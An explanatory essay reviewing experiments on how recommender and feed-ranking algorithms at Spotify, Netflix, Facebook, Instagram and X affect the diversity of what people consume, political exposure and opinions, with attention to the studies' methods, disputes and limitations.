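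Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomized test on 540,000 free users that changed how Spotify selected songs for playlists of music from particular decades. Choosing songs similar to a user's usual music, instead of the most popular ones, raised plays by 25.66% among people with narrow tastes and by 10.03% among people with broad tastes. Personalization by similarity therefore works best for people who already listen narrowly, and a service that judges its algorithm by average plays will see the largest gains from them.

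The average effect of recommendations on variety can hide opposite effects on different people. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, divided users into four types and found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could increase variety for some types and reduce it for others. It also compared users' listening with popular French radio stations, which tended to repeat songs more than the users did but often played more music by less popular artists. A listener who switched from radio to streaming might therefore hear fewer repeats but more music by popular artists.

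### Two months of improvements at Netflix

The experiments at Spotify and the German news site compared personalized lists with a single list for everyone or one for each demographic group. By the 2020s the large services had been personalizing for years, so a more practical question for them was what happens as the algorithm improves.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, run between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other received every improvement that Netflix released during the period, such as new model designs and different weights for plays and ratings in the training data. None of the changes was meant to favour either more or less popular titles. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix, so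 even small changes can affect what a large audience watches.

The improved recommender spread its suggestions more widely. Concentration, measured by the HHI, was 5.7% lower for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays. The smaller change in plays is unsurprising, since people can still search for a hit they have heard about or continue a series they have started.

Aridor and colleagues divided the titles into three groups by number of plays. The most popular 5% lost share, both in recommendations and in plays. Nearly all of that share went to the next 45%, and the least popular half gained almost nothing. This contradicts a common prediction that recommenders help hits and obscure titles at the expense of everything in between, and it gives little support to the hope that they help the most obscure titles.

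Individual viewers' viewing time rose by 0.37%, their plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles they watched by 1.2%. Netflix counts each episode of a series as a play, so the larger rise in titles means that people were trying more programmes as well as watching more episodes. Their range may not have widened, though, since the extra titles could be similar to what they already watched.

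It is also unclear whether people liked the new selection better. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the proportion of titles they watched for that long fell slightly, as did the proportion they rated positively. Aridor and colleagues think that better recommendations led people to start some extra titles they cared less about, which would lower both proportions. When the researchers tried to allow for this, they could not tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

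### Why better predictions favour the middle

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which each title has general appeal and a particular appeal to each viewer:

Uᵢⱼ = μⱼ + θᵢⱼ

Uᵢⱼ is how much viewer i would enjoy title j, μⱼ is the title's general appeal, and θᵢⱼ is how far this viewer's taste for it departs from the general one. The recommender knows μⱼ but has only a noisy estimate of θᵢⱼ, which the model calls ηᵢⱼ. It gives each title a score and recommends the one with the highest:

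sᵢⱼ = μⱼ + wⱼ · ηᵢⱼ

The weight wⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the estimate is. If σ² is the variance of θ across viewers and αⱼ is the precision of the estimate, then:

wⱼ = αⱼσ² / (1 + αⱼσ²), where αⱼ = δ · λⱼ

Here λⱼ is larger for titles with more viewing data, and δ is the quality of the technology. When δ is close to zero, every weight is too, so the score is just the title's general appeal and the system recommends the biggest hit to everyone. Popularity bias arises in this model because, when information about a person is poor, the safest prediction is that they like what most people like.

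Suppose a blockbuster has a general appeal of 2, a moderately popular documentary 1 and an obscure film 0. The system estimates one viewer's personal taste at 2 for the documentary and 0 for the blockbuster. If the documentary's taste estimate is given a weight of 0.4, the documentary scores 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 and ranks below the blockbuster, which scores 2. If better technology raises that weight to 0.6, the documentary scores 2.2 and ranks above the blockbuster.

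The obscure film has much less data, so its weight might start at 0.1. With σ² set to 1, the same improvement in technology raises the weight only to 0.2. Even for a viewer with an estimated personal taste of 3 for the film, its score is only 0.6, and the system still recommends the blockbuster. Few people have an obscure film as their favourite, so identifying those viewers correctly would change total viewing very little.

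The model also explains why total viewing rises. Some people would watch nothing if the older system recommended the blockbuster, but they watch the documentary when they see it.

In this model, the titles that gain most change as a recommender improves. A primitive system improves mainly by matching people to hits. Once it does that well, the gains move to moderately popular titles, and only an extremely good system would do much for the rest. The Netflix results fit the intermediate stage, but they don't test the whole mechanism. Aridor and colleagues assume in their main model that moderately popular titles gain most, and justify this with the statistical account above. The experiment did not separately vary how much data each title had or how precisely the system could estimate a viewer's taste.

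### Simulating older algorithms

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a statistical model to 35 days of Netflix viewing by about two million US users, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. The model separates a person's own taste for a title, inferred from their viewing history, from the added chance that they watch it because it was recommended. The researchers then used the model to estimate what people would watch if Netflix went back to simpler recommender systems.

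| Simulated replacement | Change in engagement | Change in HHI of viewing | Change in Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. Matrix factorization, the method the Netflix Prize made famous, concentrates viewing almost as much as a list of hits does. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated shop, a basic personalized algorithm also produced concentration much closer to the level with a bestseller list than to the level with no recommendations. The current Netflix system, however, concentrates viewing only slightly more than random suggestions do, and it keeps far more people watching.

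The HHI and the Gini coefficient lead to different conclusions because they respond to different parts of the catalogue. A list of hits increases the largest shares, which dominate the HHI. The Gini coefficient compares all 7,000 titles, and viewing is very unequal under every system.

Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model against a separate experiment in which Netflix made some categories of title more prominent and others less. The model's predictions of what viewers would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they watched. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of moderate changes to the recommendations, but replacing the whole system is a much larger change. The simulation also used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorization, so the 37.5% figure may overstate how concentrated viewing was under the system Netflix used a decade earlier.

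The model also cannot fully separate taste from recommendation. It infers taste from what people have watched, and they watched much of it because Netflix recommended it. If years of recommendations have changed what someone likes, the model counts the changed preferences as that person's own taste. The simulation therefore cannot detect the long-term narrowing that worried Pariser.

### The company's choice of baseline and catalogue

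The Netflix experiment has six authors, all of whom worked for the company during the project. The simulation also has six, of whom five were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company and one was a paid contractor. Netflix benefits from the conclusion that its recommender both pleases viewers and spreads attention. Employment alone is a weak reason to reject the results, since Spotify staff helped write both Spotify papers, which reported less welcome findings. Selective publication is a more serious concern, because Netflix runs this type of experiment periodically and a single published one cannot show whether other rounds of improvements also reduced concentration.

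The baseline also limits the conclusion, because the control group had a highly developed recommender that was at most two months out of date. The experiment shows that recent improvements slightly reduced concentration, but the system as a whole may still have increased it. The simulation's random suggestions come closer to testing the whole system's effect, but they still fill the home screen with titles that subscribers might not otherwise have considered. Neither study includes a version of Netflix in which subscribers browse a neutral list or rely on reviews and friends.

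Both studies also begin after Netflix has decided which programmes to license or produce. Even the least popular half of its catalogue consists of titles the company chose. A film that Netflix turned down has no share of viewing to measure, so licensing decisions could reduce a subscriber's options even while viewing became less concentrated by every measure.

The recommender may also affect which titles Netflix buys. Aridor and colleagues conclude that moderately popular titles become a better investment as algorithms improve, because the service can find the right audience for them. If Netflix buys accordingly, its subscribers will have more of these titles to choose from, but an obscure film that the algorithm still can't match to its few admirers would be less likely to enter the catalogue.

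## Facebook and Instagram: the experiments around the 2020 US election

Users of a social network choose much of what can appear in their feeds, whereas Netflix chooses the titles in its catalogue. Feeds usually draw on accounts the user already follows, as Nyhan, Settle and colleagues note in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). In 2020 a Facebook feed consisted mainly of posts from friends, groups and Pages (the public accounts of organisations and well-known people). A politically one-sided feed could therefore come from the ranking algorithm, which Pariser blamed, from the user's choice of accounts, or from both.

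Researchers tried to separate these causes in a set of studies around the November 2020 presidential election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave outside academics data on nearly all its US users and let them change the feeds of thousands of volunteers.

### Who controlled the research

Researchers at Meta started the project by approaching Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 more academics to join them. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics selected the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. They took no payment from Meta and registered their analysis plans before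 the data were available.

Meta still had a large role. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta funded the research and supplied 12 co-authors of the paper on chronological feeds. Its staff worked on the code, and the academics received platform-wide data only in aggregated form, to protect users' privacy. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the project's appointed independent observer, called the studies rigorous and transparent. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes him as also saying that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

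These terms make it unlikely that Meta suppressed an unwelcome result. They protect less against the possibility that outsiders didn't know which questions to ask, or that Meta changed the platform while an experiment was running.

### What US users saw

Nyhan and colleagues first measured the feeds of US adults between June and September 2020, when 231 million people in the country used Facebook each month. A Facebook classifier gave each user a score from 0 for left-leaning to 1 for right-leaning. A Page's or group's score was the average for its audience. The researchers treated users above 0.5 as conservative and the rest as liberal. They counted sources at 0.4 or below as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and those in between as neither.

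The median user got 50.4% of the content they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. Like-minded sources supplied more than three-quarters of the content for 20.6% of users and less than a quarter for 23.1%. Only 32.2% of users got a quarter or more of their content from opposing sources. Daily users had nearly the same mix as everyone else.

A post counts as "like-minded" if its source shares the user's politics, whatever the post is about, so a cousin's wedding photographs count if the cousin votes the same way. The median share from like-minded sources was 55% for political posts and 47% for news, so the pattern extends to politics, but political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed and news 6.7%.

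These figures alone cannot show that ranking narrowed anything, since people's friends offline also tend to share their politics.

### Counting by website or by link

In another of the project's papers, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues examined the question of cause using data on 208 million US users and about 640,000 political news links from 35,000 websites. For each link, they compared the people who could have seen it because a friend, group or Page had posted it, the people who did see it, and the people who clicked or reacted. If the audience that saw the links is more divided than the audience that could have seen them, ranking may be responsible.

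Their measure of division, the segregation index, comes from earlier research on news audiences. If Cⱼ conservatives and Lⱼ liberals see item j, and the totals over all items are C and L, then:

S = Σ (Cⱼ/C) · sⱼ − Σ (Lⱼ/L) · sⱼ, where sⱼ = Cⱼ / (Cⱼ + Lⱼ)

The first sum is the average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives see, and the second is the same average for what liberals see. The index is 0 when both sides see the same things and 1 when nothing they see overlaps. According to Iyer, the index for what people saw was about 0.35 when the items were websites.

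The segregation index was higher for what people saw than for what they could have seen, and González-Bailón and colleagues concluded that algorithmic selection was adding to segregation. In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Messing (2023) objected that the increase disappears when segregation is measured by individual link instead of by website. Messing, a former Facebook researcher, argued that counting by website hides division on sites such as YouTube, where liberals and conservatives watch different videos.

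Counting by website instead of by link could make the segregation index rise even if nobody's feed became more one-sided. Suppose half the links available to each side lead to YouTube videos that only that side watches, and the other half lead to a news site that only that side reads. The index is 1 when counted by link, because the two sides have no links in common, but 0.5 when counted by website, because both sides use YouTube. If the algorithm then drops every YouTube link, the website index rises to 1 while the link index stays at 1. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), a longer analysis, Messing suggests that something like this happened, because posts linking to mixed sites may have ranked lower.

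González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure for links hides opposite effects. The actual audiences for links posted by users and Pages were more segregated than the potential audiences, while those for links posted in groups were substantially less segregated. They also reported that the audiences of individual links became more lopsided after ranking, especially on the right. Far more links reached an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one.

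Messing's objection to counting by website is convincing, and the original paper warned that doing so understates segregation. The reply shows that an average of zero can include narrowing for some kinds of content. But both sides compared audiences before and after selection, without a group whose feeds were unranked. Both also accept that Facebook's suggestions of friends, Pages and groups may have affected which links were available to a user in the first place, but neither analysis measures this.

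### Replacing the ranked feed

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, compared the standard ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. They recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of both platforms' feeds and randomly selected some to switch to the newest-first version. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with about 23,000 participants on Facebook.

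People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those with the ranked feed. The University of Texas at Austin reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US monthly user, and those with the chronological feed 37% more. Iyer reports that use of TikTok and YouTube increased, so some of the time went to other services that have their own recommenders.

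The content changed too:

| Type of content | Share of ranked Facebook feed | Change with chronological feed | Share of ranked Instagram feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative, so untrustworthy sources went from 2.6% of the Facebook feed to about 4.4%.

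On Facebook, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the ranked feed and 48.1% of the chronological one, a modest narrowing of the kind Pariser predicted in his filter-bubble thesis. But ranking also raised the share from opposing sources, from 18.7% to 20.7%. The ratio of like-minded to opposing content, which is the important comparison for the thesis, was therefore about 2.6 to 1 in both feeds. The share from sources in between, such as moderate friends and Pages with mixed audiences, fell from about 33% in the chronological feed to 26% in the ranked one. If the three kinds of source are treated as three options, the effective number of options was about 2.8 in the average chronological feed and 2.7 in the average ranked one.

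Most of the imbalance therefore existed without ranking. Users who switched to the chronological feed still saw far more from like-minded sources than from opposing ones, because those were the accounts they followed.

Political posts, which worry critics most, followed a different pattern from the feed as a whole. Messing points to a table in the paper's supplement showing that ranking reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources, compared with the chronological feed. The supplement also reports that ranking reduced political news from partisan sources. But ranking reduced political content in general, and the supplement has no matching figure for political posts from opposing sources, so it's unclear whether the ranked feed showed a fairer mix of politics or simply less of it.

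González-Bailón and Lazer interpret the experiment differently. They say it found that ranking increased like-minded posts more than it decreased opposing ones. But in the published figures, ranking increased the proportions of both.

The surveys showed no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

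### Cutting like-minded content by a third

Nyhan and colleagues tested a more direct remedy over the same three months. For some of their 23,377 participants, Facebook moved all content from like-minded friends, groups and Pages, political or not, down the feed. The researchers used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

The average like-minded share fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. On a typical day, participants saw 92 items from like-minded sources instead of 143. The space did not go mainly to the other side:

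| Facebook feed | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| Reshared posts removed | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% |

Even at full strength, the demotion left more like-minded than opposing content in participants' feeds. A ranking algorithm can only reorder the posts it has, and few people follow many accounts from the other side. Participants also reacted somewhat against the change, engaging with the like-minded posts they saw at a higher rate than the control group and with opposing posts at a lower rate. Their total time on Facebook barely changed.

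This is still good evidence that a platform can widen exposure considerably without users spending less time on it, at least for three months. Uncivil content also fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81% of what participants saw, and content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%.

None of this had a measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had specified in advance, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. If people's ratings of the opposing party had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, 0.12 standard deviations would be 2.4 points. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

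### Exposure and attitudes

Much of the public argument about these studies failed to separate whether ranking narrowed what people saw from whether it changed what they thought. When the studies were published, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that they added to research finding little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. He was describing the attitude results, but a reader could easily take his statement as clearing the algorithm altogether. *Science* put the words "Wired to Split" on its cover, which suggests the opposite, and Meta asked for a question mark. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Wagner and officials at *Science* said that Meta was overstating or mischaracterizing some of the findings. Messing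 thought that both the company and the journal had gone beyond the data.

In the experiments, changing the algorithm had large effects on what people saw but no detectable effect on their political attitudes over three months. People can lose options without changing their minds, so the two findings are consistent.

In a third experiment, Facebook removed reshared posts from participants' feeds, which cut the political news they saw by more than half. Participants then knew less about recent news. Iyer notes that this loss of knowledge appeared among the participants themselves but was not clear in estimates weighted to represent US users in general. So there is some evidence that narrower exposure left people less informed without making them more or less partisan.

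Two further studies from the project went beyond changing how the feed was ranked. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that hiding political adverts from some users for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on knowledge or polarization. Another experiment had people deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, quotes its estimate that leaving Facebook slightly reduced voting for Donald Trump, a result that just missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. If giving up Facebook altogether has an effect this hard to detect, reordering the feed is unlikely to have a large one.

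### Emergency measures during the experiment

The results of an experiment that compares a chronological feed with an algorithmic one depend on which version of the algorithm was in use. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Participants with the standard feed therefore saw an unusually cautious version of it for part of the study.

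Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. A considerable part of that gap may therefore have come from the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the periods don't match exactly, that the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge of election misinformation could mean the measures' effect was larger than 24%.

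Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. They accepted that readers should not apply the findings to algorithms used outside the study period, but maintained their overall conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the measures, but Wagner said that although Facebook had announced them publicly, the project's researchers had not discussed them widely.

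The criticism seriously weakens one claim, that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects users from untrustworthy sources, but it may not reverse the result. If the measures lowered the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been about 3.4% in the ranked feed without them, still below the 4.4% in the chronological feed.

The emergency measures are a weaker objection to the findings on like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues tracked the daily share of content from like-minded sources in a control group with the standard feed, and it stayed roughly stable from September to December, before and after the election. If the emergency measures had greatly changed the balance between like-minded and other sources, that share should have changed too.

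The academics had to register their plans in advance, while Meta could change the algorithm at any time without telling anyone. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could adjust its feed to influence the results of such research, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so.

### Three months after years of ranking

Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. By 2020 most participants had spent years with a ranked feed, and three months without it might not undo any influence it had on their opinions. They had also started following their accounts during those years, and Facebook may have suggested some of them. A chronological feed removes the ranking but still shows posts from those accounts.

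Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effect by how long people had been on Facebook. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because even the newer users had had ranked feeds since they joined.

For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content but did not test increasing it, so they could not rule out that adding it increases polarization more than removing it reduces polarization. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which switching ranking on shifted political opinions, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

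Effects too small for the surveys to detect, such as 0.01 standard deviations every three months, could also add up. Over ten years, that would come to 0.4 standard deviations if none of it faded, although the effects of political messages usually do fade. Dean Eckles, who studies social networks, wrote down predictions before the results came out and reports in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* that most of the predicted effects on attitudes lay within the experiments' margins of error. The null results are strong evidence against large, fast effects of the feed but weak evidence against slow ones.

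### What ranking does to what people post

All these experiments changed some users' feeds and left everyone else's alone. That design cannot detect an influence that reaches both groups equally, such as the supply of posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages, people who post learn from this, and the range of material available to everyone gradually changes.

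Ranking can change what people post, which affects users with chronological feeds as well as those with ranked ones. Suppose the administrator of a local Page finds that a careful post about school funding gets three comments and a furious one gets fifty, and so writes more furious posts. Followers in both the chronological and ranked groups see them, so comparing these followers shows no difference.

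Other people's ranked feeds also affect the chronological group more directly. A friend who finds an article in a ranked feed may reshare it, and it then appears in the chronological feed as an ordinary new post. Iyer lists this among the limitations that Guess and colleagues raised themselves. Because of both problems, the chronological feed in the experiment differed from what users would see on a Facebook without ranking. Eckles also describes a feedback loop in which people with a chronological feed log in less, so they post less and receive fewer likes and comments, which leads them to log in even less. This hardly affects anyone else when only one group of volunteers has the chronological feed, but there would be much less to read if every user switched.

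The argument about supply is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed over 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment drew much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. But candidates wrote mostly about the subjects voters cared about, and those who gained most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them.

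Candidates have to answer to voters, though, unlike Pages that make money from clicks. Ramaswamy and Bailey also studied which subjects candidates chose, not how angrily they wrote about them. To measure the effect on the supply of posts directly, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole networks of friends together, so that people got likes and comments from friends whose feeds had also changed.

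## X: switching the ranked feed on and off

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who already had it. On X, formerly Twitter, researchers could also switch ranking on for people who weren't using it, because in 2023 every user had both a chronological feed and a ranked one. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab reordered those posts, left some out and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

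Gauthier and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation, and randomly assigned each of them to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and answering a second survey, which 4,965 completed. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one.

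The design therefore contains two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, about half switched to the ranked one. Of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, about half switched to the chronological one.

### What ranking did to exposure

Some participants (784 at the start and 599 at the end) also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts on each tab, which allowed a comparison of each person's two feeds. A language model sorted the posts by type of account and political leaning, and human annotators checked a sample of the results.

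| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |

The last column compares each person's own two feeds, so it doesn't exactly match the averages beside it.

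Official accounts and a residual category made up the remaining tenth of each feed and barely changed. Treating the five types of account as options gives an effective number of about 3.8 options in the average chronological feed and 3.4 in the average ranked one. By this measure, ranking narrowed the feed, mainly by replacing news with entertainment and activism. The ranked feed may still have shown more individual accounts, since it wasn't limited to those the user followed.

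Ranking also favoured posts that were already popular. The mean number of likes per post was 2,781 in the chronological feed and 13,212 in the ranked one. A few viral posts inflate both means, but the medians, 40 and 933, differ by an even larger ratio. A quarter of the posts had four likes or fewer in the chronological feed and 174 or fewer in the ranked one. An acquaintance's post with three likes therefore had little chance of appearing near the top of the ranked feed.

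The gap in likes probably overstates how much the algorithm favors popular posts. The chronological feed shows the newest posts, which have had less time to collect likes, and posts that the algorithm promotes get more likes as a result.

### A common tilt and a personal bubble

With ranking on, conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content X showed to Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. If the ranking created filter bubbles, it should have made Republicans' feeds more conservative but Democrats' feeds more liberal.

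The push towards conservative posts made the political mix slightly less one-sided for Democrats. If liberal and conservative posts are counted as two options, the effective number of options in the group's average feed rose from about 1.2 to 1.4. For Republicans and Independents, it stayed just under 2. A feed can therefore shift towards one side without narrowing the mix. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans and its political content leaned liberal, so the push brought the overall balance a little closer to even.

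A bubble and a tilt also call for different tests and have different consequences. Bubbles make users' feeds differ from one another, so researchers can look for them by comparing feeds across users. A common tilt shifts everyone's feed in the same direction, so researchers can detect it only by comparing feeds with a baseline such as the chronological feed. A story that one person's bubble excludes may still reach that person through a friend with a different feed, but if ranking pushes news reports down for everyone, the friend is also less likely to have seen it.

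X's algorithm also personalized the feed to some extent. Among posts by political activists, it boosted those from the user's own side more, for Democrats as well as for Republicans and Independents.

The experiment does not establish why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm also favoured right-wing content after the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in that setting was more conservative content. In a country where left-wing posts drew the most replies, the same algorithm could favour left-wing posts.

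Ranking by engagement can also show users posts they disagree with, because people respond to things that annoy them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the two feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a survey of personal values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. This is evidence against the idea that ranking shows people only what they agree with. It is weaker evidence that ranking widens their choice, since a feed can be full of infuriating posts from the other side but contain few of its better arguments.

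### Switching on and switching off

The survey results differed sharply between the two experiments:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Thought investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
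| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently from the other three groups, all of whom had used the ranked feed recently. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, former chronological users gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along.

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which reduces the risk of picking out a chance result. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. This second experiment had three times as many participants, so it would almost certainly have detected a reversal of the same size.

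The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. As in the Meta experiment, neither switch changed affective polarization, though other researchers have since changed it by reranking hostile posts on X. The switches also didn't change which party people identified with, perhaps because opinions about a current war or court case change more easily than party loyalty.

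### How followed accounts preserve past recommendations

The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that people follow accounts they discover through ranking and keep following them. A user who switches from the chronological feed to the ranked one may come across a conservative activist and follow the account. If the user later switches back, the activist's posts will appear in the chronological feed too. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years already follows many such accounts, so their posts remain when ranking is switched off.

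Gauthier and colleagues tested part of this by examining the chronological tabs of people in both groups, including those who were using the ranked feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that tab was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher for those who had spent seven weeks with ranking than for those who had not. The share of posts by conservative activists was 28% higher. The two groups' chronological tabs did not differ in this way at the start of the experiment. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on these shares.

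Comparing the two feeds may therefore understate ranking's total effect on someone who has already used the ranked feed. The same objection applies to the Meta experiments, and this result supports it, though it comes from a different platform.

Some of ranking's effects reversed when people switched to the chronological feed. They saw more posts from liberal news outlets (by 0.50 standard deviations) and from conservative ones (by 0.28). Presumably, they already followed these outlets, but the algorithm had ranked the posts too low for them to see.

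### How well the explanation holds up

The evidence on followed accounts comes from the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, and only 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. Each half of that smaller group had fewer than 300 people, so a rise from 8.0% to 11.7% means about ten more people followed a conservative account. The analysis of chronological tabs used an even smaller group, the participants who ran the extension. Both results are statistically significant, but their exact size is very uncertain.

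No participant switched ranking on and then off again. The conclusion that its effects persist comes from comparing two groups who had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the sample to even out these differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who seek out a setting that most users ignore may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the result. Random assignment shows that ranking changed the opinions of people who had chosen the chronological feed, but not that it had earlier changed the opinions of the other 76%.

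Ranking changed both the accounts people followed and their opinions, but the experiment also can't show that the first change caused the second. Some people may have changed their minds first and then looked for accounts that agreed with them. Opinions can also last without reinforcement, so switching ranking off for seven weeks might have little effect regardless of whom people followed. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the team had not expected effects in only one direction. The explanation therefore needs a test designed for it, such as switching ranking on and off for the same people.

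Noncompliance is a smaller worry. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this only for those who ran the extension, 89% of whom were on the right tab when it ran. If people ignored their assignment, the measured effects would normally be too small. About 22% of participants dropped out, at nearly the same rate in both assigned groups, and the main results held after a statistical check for selective dropout.

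Twitter had offered a ranked feed since 2016, so people switched to it in the experiment had probably used it before. Some people on the chronological feed may already have followed accounts they found through ranking. If so, the experiment would understate the effect of ranking on someone who had never used it. It also covered only people who used X at least several times a month, so it cannot show how ranking affects newcomers who follow almost no accounts.

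### What X has changed since 2023

X has since changed the ranking system that participants used in 2023. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the 2023 version collected about 1,500 candidate posts per request, roughly half from accounts the user followed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, report that the code X published in 2023 also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for users who followed them and by two for everyone else. If conservative activists were more likely than others to subscribe, this could have added to the tilt.

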